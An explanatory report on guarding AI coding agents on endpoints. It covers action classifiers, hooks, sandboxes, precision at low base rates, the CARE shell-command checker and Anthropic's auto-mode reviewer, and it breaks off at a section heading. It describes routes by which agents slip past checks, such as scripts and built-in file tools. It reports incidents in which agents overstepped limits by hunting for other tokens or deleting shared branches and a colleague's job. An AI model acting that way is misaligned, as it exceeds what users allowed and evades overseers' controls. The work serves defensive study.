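# Classifying and blocking risky agent actions on endpoints: credential reads, destructive commands and default-deny rules

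## What agents do on a computer and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a file reader or a shell (the program that takes text commands and starts other programs). Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI often run on an endpoint, a laptop or workstation that a person also uses. They read source files, run tests, install packages and delete files they no longer need. Nearly all of these actions are routine, but an occasional one would expose a password or destroy someone's work, and several kinds of software try to catch such actions before they run. An action classifier labels the requested action by its kind or its risk. It can be a rule-based classifier, which applies fixed rules, or a model reviewer, which is itself a language model. An endpoint policy is a set of rules, usually from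 an administrator, that determines which actions may run.

### From the model to the operating system

The model produces text and cannot open or delete a file itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which requests one action and gives its arguments. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the model as only proposing the call, which other software must then run. On an endpoint, that software is the harness, the program around the model that assembles its context, passes on its tool calls and applies permissions.

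Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces a call through Codex CLI. The harness first sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, the current directory, the user's request and a definition of each tool. For the shell tool, the definition lists a command, a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, so the model calls the shell tool with a working directory and a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt under a shared identifier, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers with a message to the user instead of another tool call. One request can take hundreds of rounds, so a check that needs a person's attention each time could need it hundreds of times.

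The command normally runs with the user's own permissions, even though no one granted them to the agent. Operating systems attach permissions to identities. On Windows, according to OpenAI's account of building a sandbox for Codex there, each user has a security identifier, and the access lists on files and directories refer to these identifiers. A new process ordinarily inherits the identity of the process that started it. The user started the harness, which started the shell, which started the command, so the system treats the command's request for a file as the user's request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this a significant and often overlooked attack surface. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that commands in Claude Code also inherit the harness's environment variables by default, including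 any credentials in them.

### Two ordinary actions that can do harm

A credential read is access to a file or store that holds passwords, keys or tokens. For example, an agent might open `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools keep cloud access keys. A destructive command deletes or overwrites data in a way that is hard to undo, such as deleting a directory and everything below it.

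Reading a credentials file and deleting a directory are both sometimes what the user wants. A deployment to Amazon's cloud often needs the keys in that file, and NVIDIA gives reading a particular SSH key as an example of an operation that a policy may have to permit. Developers delete whole directories of compiled output several times a day, but the same command run on a folder of uncommitted work can destroy a month's work. Telling the good case from the bad one mostly requires information outside the command: what the user asked for, what the directory contains, and where the key goes next.

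Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a model reviewer for that product, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager help.** The agent pursues the user's goal past what the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.
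- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what the action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Instructions hidden in a file, web page or tool output turn the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

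The response in all four cases is to block the action, and a check doesn't need to work out the cause first. But the causes leave different evidence. A prompt injection puts hostile text in the agent's context, where software can search for it. The token search in Anthropic's log was a plausible next step in solving the user's problem and involved no hostile text, so a check that looks for signs of malice would have found nothing.

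### Where a check can sit

The harness is the earliest place an action can be stopped. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's reference page on permissions, the harness compares tool calls with allow, ask and deny rules, and instructions to the model cannot change what those rules permit. Because a rule works on the tool's name and arguments, one that forbids reading the credential file stops the built-in file reader and common shell commands that name the file, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic says its rules for shell commands cover the form of a command that the model usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program. They protect reasonably well against honest mistakes, since a mistaken agent has no reason to phrase its command oddly, but under prompt injection an attacker may influence the phrasing.

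An agent bypasses a check, deliberately or not, when it causes a forbidden effect by a route that the check does not cover or misreads. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule about committing code, which a harness cannot apply when the commit happens inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

A hook acts at nearly the same point. It is a program supplied by the user or administrator, which the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each tool call. Anthropic's hook documentation gives the example of a request to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a forced delete of a directory tree. The harness passes the request to a short script, which detects the forced delete and returns a denial. The harness then cancels the call and shows the model the reason. The blocked command is very probably harmless, since a build directory under /tmp is usually disposable. For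 a milder delete, the script returns nothing, which does not count as approval, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules. A hook can apply any logic, including a query to a language model, but it works from the request and cannot control what the command does once it has started.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches process behaviour across the machine, raises alerts and sometimes blocks actions, so it can detect the script that opens the credential file. However, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), who built a detection system for agents at Uber, note in *ADR* that existing EDR tools record a file write but not the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning or the tool involved. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that its behavioural engine cannot distinguish some agent activity on customers' machines from what an attacker might do. Uber's system recovers the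 missing context from the session records that agents keep on disk. Its sensor runs hourly, which is too late to prevent an action, so the company uses hooks to block the most serious credential leaks.

An operating-system sandbox limits the files and network that a process can reach. The limit applies to every process a command starts, regardless of the command's text. OpenAI's documentation for Codex distinguishes this boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. But a sandbox has no information about why a process uses a resource, and a default configuration can allow both example actions. Claude Code's sandbox allows writes inside the working directory, so it permits deleting the project's own source tree. It also allows reads of almost the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes `~/.aws/credentials` unless the path is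 added to a list of denied reads.

Sandboxes also don't cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the built-in file tools. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. According to a University of Vermont IT page, users cannot override a deny rule from the organisation's managed settings, but they can widen the sandbox's list of readable paths. Administrators can prevent this with a separate managed setting.

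The problem in all these places is that the information about an action's purpose and the power to block it sit at different levels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this with a web browser, where the operating system can restrict which files the browser writes, while the browser, which has the relevant information, controls which cookies go to which site. The paper argues that agents have no such intermediate layer because they turn a general instruction straight into low-level actions. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes to join the levels by first evaluating the agent's intent, then having the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforce a list of permitted operations based on that evaluation.

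Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects supply to agents and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or put conditions on an action. Of these, 83% concerned something software could observe on the system, but only 26% of that group specified the commands and paths involved. The rest depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. Many of the statements concern working practice ("run tests before committing") rather than security, so the share of security rules that an administrator could write in advance may differ from 26%. Still, the results suggest that a fixed rule set will lack a good deal of context.

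### Allow, ask, deny and log only

A check can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person and hold the action until they answer. OpenAI explains that in Codex, the person can approve a single action or that type of action for the rest of the session. The broader approval is in effect a new rule. Asking also requires someone to be there to answer. Claude Code has a mode that denies calls that would otherwise need a prompt.

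Log only means that the action runs and the software records it. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of audit logging as one of ten security mechanisms found across 40 coding harnesses. Logging doesn't prevent any action, but it helps with a later investigation, and an administrator can use it to see what a new rule would have blocked before enforcing the rule.

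A policy must also specify what happens to actions that no rule mentions. A default-deny policy blocks every action that is not on its allowlist, the list of permitted actions. A denylist policy blocks only the actions it lists and lets the rest run. The term "default-deny" is used loosely. NVIDIA, for example, recommends it for unlisted actions but lets the user approve them case by case, so the outcome in practice is "ask".

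### How many blocks are correct

Any check makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate. The share of blocks that are justified depends on these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

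Write *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate. Out of *N* actions, *bN* are dangerous and the check blocks *DbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless and the check blocks *F*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. The share of blocks that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

precision = *Db* / (*Db* + *F*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate blocks 9 of the 10, plus about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 109 blocks are correct, a precision of 8.3%. Precision changes as follows when the detection rate stays at 90%.

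| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The ratio of correct blocks to false ones is (*D*/*F*) × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *D* is the detection rate, *F* is the false positive rate and *b* is the base rate of dangerous actions. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% improves this ratio by about a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value improves it tenfold. When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are correct only if the false positive rate is lower than roughly the base rate. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor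 that limits their performance.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for hijacked sessions in the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, however, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision varied between 0.039 and 0.117 depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

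A system that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use if attacks are rare. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, Li and colleagues report that their system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks and caught 67% of 42 attacks. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, if one task in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 18 would be correct.

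The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a denial and usually finds another way, so a false positive leads to about one retry, according to Anthropic. At Uber, a false alarm can set off an expensive incident response. A precision of 8% might therefore be tolerable in Claude Code but far too low at Uber.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

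The formula needs a detection rate, a false positive rate and a base rate, and no usual kind of evidence supplies all three. Tests on labelled commands give the first two, but whoever assembled the test set chose its base rate. In the test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Whoever labelled the commands has also already decided whether a given delete was dangerous, which is often the hard part. Developers can measure false positives on real traffic from their own products, but they choose the data, and real dangerous actions are scarce. Anthropic had 52 for its test of auto mode.

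Published rule sets show which actions a policy is meant to block, but not how often the rules fire or what gets past them.

Controlled trials run the same task with a mechanism on and off, so they can show whether the mechanism changes how many attacks succeed or how much work gets finished. Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 such trials across six harnesses. They planted misleading or malicious material in the task environments, so the results give no base rate for ordinary work. They also used only one language model, so the results may not carry over to others. Experiments with people can measure how often a reviewer notices a dangerous request under set conditions, but a short session is weaker evidence of how attentive the same person would be after months of clicking "approve".

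Records from deployed endpoints show which rules fire during real work, but they seldom establish whether a blocked action was dangerous, and an action that no rule caught may leave no entry. They can also cover a narrow population. Sophos's figures cover seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines, and The Hacker News (2026) cautioned that one vendor's fleet is not an industry census. Incident reports and security reviews can prove that a particular failure is possible, but they do not count how often the same check worked.

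## Labelling shell commands with fixed rules: tests on labelled commands

One way to test an action classifier is to give it commands already labelled dangerous or harmless and count its errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE* with a checker that relies mostly on fixed rules, and they published enough of its scoring tables for a reader to recompute individual verdicts. The checker, CARE (Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine), receives one shell command at a time, just before the harness would run it. It can also use the locations of the project and the user's home directory and the targets of file links, but it has no access to the user's request, the conversation or earlier commands. It allows the command, denies it or marks it with a warning, and a language model decides some of the warnings.

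### How CARE scores a command

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form. It removes the wrapper when one shell only starts another, makes the quoting consistent and reverses simple obfuscation. It does this without running anything, and it keeps the original text so that later rules can match either version.

A parser then turns the command into a syntax tree, which separates the program's name from its arguments and shows pipes, redirections and nested commands. The most severe feature in the tree sets a structure score. An ordinary pipe between two programs scores 0.05, while a pipe that feeds text straight into an interpreter such as bash or Python scores 1.00. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command at once.

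CARE uses the program's name to assign a semantic class. Its lexicon sorts about 250 names into nine classes and has a fallback for names it doesn't list.

| Semantic class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Local write | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Unknown | 0.35 | any program not in the lexicon |
| Network fetch | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync`, `scp` |
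| Execution chain | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Sensitive write | 0.70 | writes to `/etc/` or `/boot/` |
| Privilege or permission | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Persistence | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl` |
| Resource abuse | 0.85 | endless process creation |
| Destructive | 1.00 | `mkfs`, `shred`, deleting the root directory |

Certain flags and targets raise the score, up to a maximum of 1. Programs with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as `find` and `docker`, have their own sub-rules.

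Next, CARE extracts every file path in the command, scores each by its sensitivity and by whether the command reads or writes it, and uses the highest score. Reading a file under `/etc/` or `/var/log/` scores 0.10 and writing one scores 0.70. Secret stores, such as SSH keys and `~/.aws/credentials`, score 0.85 for both reading and writing, because just reading a secret can do harm. Raw disks and the file of password hashes score 1.00. Paths inside the project or `/tmp` score 0, so the path score cannot distinguish a folder of compiled output from one of uncommitted work.

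The last component is a bank of 139 patterns for known kinds of attack. Each pattern has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the pattern's origin: 1.00 if it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, 0.85 if it comes from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs open to misuse, and 0.60 if the researchers wrote it themselves. Again the highest value counts. CARE then adds up the four components:

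score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, warns about those from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies those at 0.35 or above. The researchers tuned these thresholds on separate data. The score is a rough measure of risk, so 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm.

A warning goes through another set of fixed rules before any model reviews it. CARE denies the command if it touches a secret store or writes to a protected path, if a catalogued pattern scores at least 0.80, or if the semantic score is at least 0.70 in a high-risk class. Only the remaining warnings go to a model reviewer, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The reviewer receives the command, the score and the identifiers of the rules that fired, and is instructed to answer "dangerous" when unsure. It can therefore release a command that the rules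 flagged, but it can't stop one that they allowed. When the researchers ran CARE with rules alone, every warning counted as a block.

### Four commands worked through

Four commands between them reach each of these outcomes.

| Command | Semantic | Path | Pattern | Structure | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/etc/os-release` | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | Allowed |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.255 | Warning, then denied by the secret-store rule |
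| Delete the system logs recursively | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.885 | Denied |
| Copy a build to another machine with `rsync` | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Warning, then allowed by the model |

The file `/etc/os-release` holds the operating system's name and version. A cruder rule that blocked everything under `/etc/`, a sensitive directory, would stop routine reads of this file. Scoring reads and writes differently avoids that false alarm.

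The credential read also uses `cat`, so only the path distinguishes the two commands. The row assumes that no pattern matches. A pattern score of about 0.32 or more would push the total over 0.35 and lead to a direct denial. Either way, CARE blocks the read without passing it to the model. This stops a prompt-injected agent from printing the keys, but it also stops an agent that needs them for a deployment the user requested. If a deployment tool opens the same file internally, the path doesn't appear on the command line, so the path score for that command would be zero.

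The component scores for the log deletion come from a worked trace that Liu and colleagues published for a disguised version of the command. Removing the disguise reduces the structure score to zero and the total from 0.975 to 0.885. The general scoring tables give slightly different component scores and a total of about 0.81. CARE denies the command at all three totals.

The `rsync` transfer's score was within 0.005 of the threshold for direct denial. If its pattern had scored 0.77 instead of 0.75, CARE would have blocked a harmless deployment without a model review. Whether the model reviews a case therefore depends on small differences in hand-chosen numbers.

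### The 549-command test

The main test set contained 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. Of the dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a library of small security tests that imitate attackers' techniques. Another 71 came from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky tasks for coding agents, and the researchers added 12 well-known attacks. Nearly all the harmless commands came from NL2Bash, which pairs shell commands with plain-language descriptions. The researchers tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands. They didn't divide commands built from the same template between the tuning and test sets, so CARE wasn't tested on near-copies of its tuning data.

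| Guard | Detection rate | False positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (fixed rules) | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety model) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
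| CARE, rules alone | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with model referral | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE with referral caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones. With so few false alarms, the false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.6%. The comparison also somewhat favours CARE. Meta and IBM built their models to judge text rather than shell commands, and OpenClaw4Layer is the researchers' own reconstruction of another group's design. CARE's patterns and the test commands also overlap in their sources, since 92 of the 139 patterns derive from ATT&CK and 62% of the dangerous commands come from a library organised around the same catalogue.

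Detection varied a good deal by the type of danger.

| Family | Dangerous commands | Detected by CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Resource abuse | 13 | 100% |
| Credential access | 38 | 92.1% |
| Destructive | 26 | 88.5% |
| Download and execute | 5 | 80.0% |
| Persistence | 24 | 75.0% |
| Permission changes | 34 | 70.6% |
| Workspace escape | 80 | 62.5% |

Credentials and disk devices have known locations, so a path table covers them well. There is no such list for workspace escape, where a command reaches outside its project, and this family accounts for 30 of the 53 misses. The groups are small (the figure for destructive commands is 23 out of 26, with an interval of roughly 71% to 96%), and the researchers describe the family labels as approximate.

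Other tests measured how much useful work the guard prevents. A model translating 300 plain-language requests into shell commands solved 57.33% of them without a guard, 57.00% with full CARE, which denied one command, and 55.67% with rules alone, which denied seven. When the model could take up to five turns per task, full CARE denied four commands and left the success rate unchanged at 65.33%. Granite Guardian, the only guard with a higher detection rate than CARE, denied 529 commands in that setting, and the success rate fell to 49.33%.

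### Which parts do the work

Removing components one at a time from the rules-only version lowered detection from 75.91% to 42.27% without semantic classes, 52.73% without path scores and 60.91% without patterns. Removing the syntax tree lowered it by less than three points. The patterns were also the main source of false alarms. Without them, the false positive rate fell from 1.82% to 0.30%, or from six harmless commands flagged to one. Removing only the ATT&CK patterns reduced false alarms by the same amount, but detection fell only to 68.18%.

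Moving the lower threshold matters more than any of this. With rules alone, raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 reduces detection to 65.00% without reducing false positives. Lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 catches 46 more dangerous commands, which raises detection to 96.82%, but also blocks 70 more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate to 23.10%.

The scoring tables suggest why the jump is so abrupt. A program missing from the lexicon scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 on its class alone, and a network fetch scores 0.12, so a threshold of 0.10 catches both. Raising the semantic weight to 0.4 lifted network fetches to 0.16, above the usual threshold, but unlisted programs only to 0.14. This change caught only one more dangerous command and blocked no more harmless ones. With a semantic weight of 0.6, both kinds of command exceed the usual threshold, and the detection and false positive rates are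 exactly those of the 0.10 threshold. Unlisted programs therefore very probably account for nearly the whole jump, and for most of the dangerous commands that CARE misses at its normal setting.

At that setting CARE lets an unfamiliar program run unless something else about the command looks bad, as a denylist would. At 0.10 it comes close to default-deny for programs, with a lexicon of about 250 names, and would interrupt almost a quarter of the harmless commands in the test. A longer lexicon would presumably reduce these interruptions, but someone would have to maintain it.

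Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, found the same weakness in short denylists. On 300 labelled actions, a list of 50 text patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. Yang's classifier, with 170 rules, missed 5.4%. The 5.4% is probably too low, since Yang wrote both the labels and the rules and used the 300 actions while developing the system. A further 630 actions came from a separate effort, but Yang added rules after the system missed some of them, so its 6.4% miss rate there isn't from an independent test either.

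### Unfamiliar commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on three more collections of dangerous commands: 69 from GTFOBins that involved programs its rule authors hadn't used, 123 from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits, and 250 disguised commands. They matched each collection with an equal number of harmless commands from a new sample. False positive rates rose to 8.13–13.04% with the model referral and 8.94–15.94% with rules alone. CARE still detected about 90% of the disguised commands. The scores for the other two sets imply that full CARE caught 41 of the 69 GTFOBins commands (59%) and 66 of the 123 exploits (54%).

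False alarms rose partly because the researchers chose 170 of the 547 harmless commands because they looked dangerous, such as one that deletes temporary files. This pool tests how well CARE classifies hard cases more than it measures the error rate in everyday use. Still, the 0.91% from the main test depended on harmless commands that resembled the tuning data, so it would be unwise to expect that rate on a new machine.

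The ranking of the guards also changed. The list of 22 text patterns, which caught 17% in the main test, did better than CARE on Exploit-DB, with about 70% detection and 1.63% false positives. Published exploits often contain the same few destructive phrases, which a simple text match can find. A detection rate therefore depends partly on which attacks are in the test set. Detectors that learn from examples can do much worse on a new collection. Those that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark of agent sessions did no better than chance at ranking the sessions in another.

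There is another reason to doubt that the harmless commands resemble an agent's. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 153,496 commands that agents used to act on a system. About a third wrote text to files, 21% ran Python scripts, 7.0% changed file permissions with `chmod`, and 3.0% were `rm`. CARE's base scores give a plain `chmod` 0.225, which is in the warn band. Because `chmod` is also in a high-risk class, the follow-up rules would deny it without calling the model. Unless the special sub-rules for `chmod` lower that score, CARE would block a command that agents use frequently, often just to make their own script runnable. A test set drawn from agents' sessions would show whether this happens.

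### When the model referral helps and when it hurts

The referral played a small role in the main test. CARE put 117 commands in the warn band, and the follow-up rules kept 94 of them denied. The model judged the other 23,
releasing three harmless `rsync` transfers and keeping 20 commands blocked. The three releases halved the false positive rate without letting any dangerous command through, but three cases are too few to rule out luck.

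The result was very different on commands that an agent had written. The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B the attack tasks from RedCode-Exec, collected 600 commands from it and ran those that each guard allowed in an isolated container. They counted a command as realised harm if it passed the guard and ran successfully. With no guard, 74.83% did. CARE's rules alone cut this to 37.33%, but adding the referral to a model raised it again to 52.50%. That model released 92 commands that the rules had blocked, and 91 more commands counted as realised harm. The measure is crude, because it doesn't check for actual damage and a model can answer an attack request with a fairly harmless command. Even so, the 91 extra successes are strong evidence that the referral weakened the guard.

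Some of the reversal follows from the design of the test. A referral that can only release commands is useful when the rules have flagged harmless ones, but all 600 commands came from attack requests. None were harmless, so any release counted against CARE. Liu and colleagues suggest that the result may also reflect using the same model to write and judge the commands, since it may have been less likely to flag its own phrasing. They didn't try a judge from another model family, so this remains a guess.

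Another experiment in the paper suggests a simpler explanation, that the model is not very good at judging these commands. When the researchers switched off the rule that keeps secret-store reads and protected writes denied, the number of commands sent to the model in the main test rose from 23 to 88. Detection fell from 75.91% to 70.00%, so about 13 more dangerous commands got through, none of them from Qwen. The false positive rate didn't improve. Referring commands to the model therefore looked safe in the main test largely because fixed rules withheld the cases it would have got wrong. A stronger model might do better, as might one that is given the user's request.

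Yang's system does the opposite with its model, DeepSeek-V3. The model reviews every action that the rules haven't blocked, and the system applies the more severe verdict, so the model can add blocks but never remove them. On the 300 actions, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, counting warnings on harmless actions as false alarms. Yang had expected the combination to be better in every respect, but a model that makes mistakes will cause some false alarms if it can only add blocks, or some missed attacks if it can only release commands. The choice between the two designs depends on how common dangerous commands are and how much trouble a false alarm causes.

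### Precision when dangerous commands are rare

Dangerous commands made up 40% of the main test set, and 98% of CARE's blocks there were correct. Such commands are far rarer in an ordinary agent's work. As a rough guide, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents appeared irreversible. That category includes actions like emailing a customer, so the dangerous share is probably well below 0.8%, though some dangerous actions, such as reading a password, don't count as irreversible.

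Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a precision of 46%. If only 0.1% were dangerous, it would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous commands and still block about 91 harmless ones, so precision would fall to 7.7%. The table shows precision for the other results, calculated the same way.

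| Version and test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 1% dangerous | Precision at 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE with referral, main test | 75.9% | 0.91% | 46% | 7.7% |
| Rules alone, main test | 75.9% | 1.82% | 30% | 4.0% |
| Rules alone, lower threshold at 0.10 | 96.8% | 23.1% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| CARE with referral, Exploit-DB | 53.7% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| CARE with referral, GTFOBins | 59.4% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

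If error rates in real use are closer to the last two rows than to the first, about 94% to 96% of blocks would be mistakes even if 1 command in 100 is dangerous.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. At 0.91% per command, an agent that runs 100 harmless commands has about a 60% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because an agent tends to repeat the same kinds of command, so some sessions would have many false blocks and others none. False alarms also accumulate when a policy has many separate rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested small models that check each action against 23 rules. The eight best had false positive rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule, but they interrupted between 12% and 32% of the harmless actions, because one mistaken rule is enough to interrupt an action. Beno, who makes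 an approval product for agents, reduced the share of harmless actions that one model interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8% by adding examples and counterexamples to each rule. A vendor that reports "1% false positives" could therefore mean the rate per rule, per command or per session, which can differ widely.

### What a test on single commands leaves out

Whether a command is safe can depend on what ran before it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the user would want only the first to run. By CARE's tables, the copy scores 0.045 and each upload 0.12, so CARE allows all three commands unless a pattern matches. Liu and colleagues place such sequences outside CARE's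 scope. Tests on isolated commands can't reveal the problem, because the upload command has no correct label on its own.

Yang's classifier keeps a history and looks for seven kinds of chains of actions, such as reading a file of secrets and later sending out its contents. Switching this component off changed none of the accuracy figures on either of Yang's test sets. But both sets consist of separate actions, so the result doesn't show whether the component works.

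Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, handles the inventory example by tracking the data. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files and network addresses the command actually uses, and attaches a sensitivity label to each file. When the agent copies the inventory, the copy keeps the label, so the second upload fails. In recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and raised a false alarm in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. The perfect score should be discounted somewhat because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy against benchmark sessions and excluded those with background processes or database queries, which Tether doesn't yet model. Some false alarms occurred because a search had opened every file on the disk, including secret ones, and Tether then treated the agent as if it had read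 them.

Watching a command's effects also covers what a script does when it runs, whereas CARE can score little more than the script's file name. Other actions never reach a shell check. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, slightly more than 45% of tool calls were shell commands, and the rest included file reads and edits through the harness's own tools. An agent that opens `~/.aws/credentials` with the built-in file reader bypasses CARE unless the harness applies a similar rule to that tool.

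Even when the rules cover every tool, some actions can't be labelled from the call alone. In Beno's example, an agent pushes code to a remote repository called "origin". Whether this is routine or a leak depends on whether "origin" is the project's own repository, which the command doesn't show. Beno marked such labels "unknown" and left them out of the error rates. That is reasonable for scoring a test, but a deployed check still has to allow or block the push.

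## Labelling actions with a language model: the developer's own measurements

In Beno's example, whether a push to "origin" is safe depends on a fact about the repository. Often, safety depends instead on what the user asked for, which is in the conversation and not in the command. In a case Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history. Some exist only on a developer's own machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The command would have been fine if the user had asked to delete those specific branches. Anthropic thinks a check should block it here, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have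 meant only the local branches.

The agent that searched for other tokens after a login error also went beyond the user's request, and any token it found might have been issued for a different task. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job" without specifying which one. The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. A check therefore needs to establish that the user wanted this kind of action and wanted it done to this target.

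A language model reviewing an agent's action can compare it with the user's request, because the model's input can include the conversation. In March 2026 Anthropic described such a reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, where it replaces most human approvals.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, plus actions that the user's rules allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project, which also run without review because the user can inspect them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

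If all of users' own allow rules stayed in force, the reviewer might have few actions left to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python to run anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that permits one test command. A narrow rule can still admit a harmful argument that its author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands, though users then wait longer.

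The tiers also let some harmful actions skip review. An agent can do damage by editing a project file, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that such edits contributed to an 81% miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Credential reads also largely skip review. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks the user the first time its file tools read something outside the working directories. If the user allows all such reads, the agent can open `~/.aws/credentials` with the built-in reader without review. The reviewer checks the agent's attempts to use the key, such as sending it to a website.

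### How the reviewer reaches a verdict

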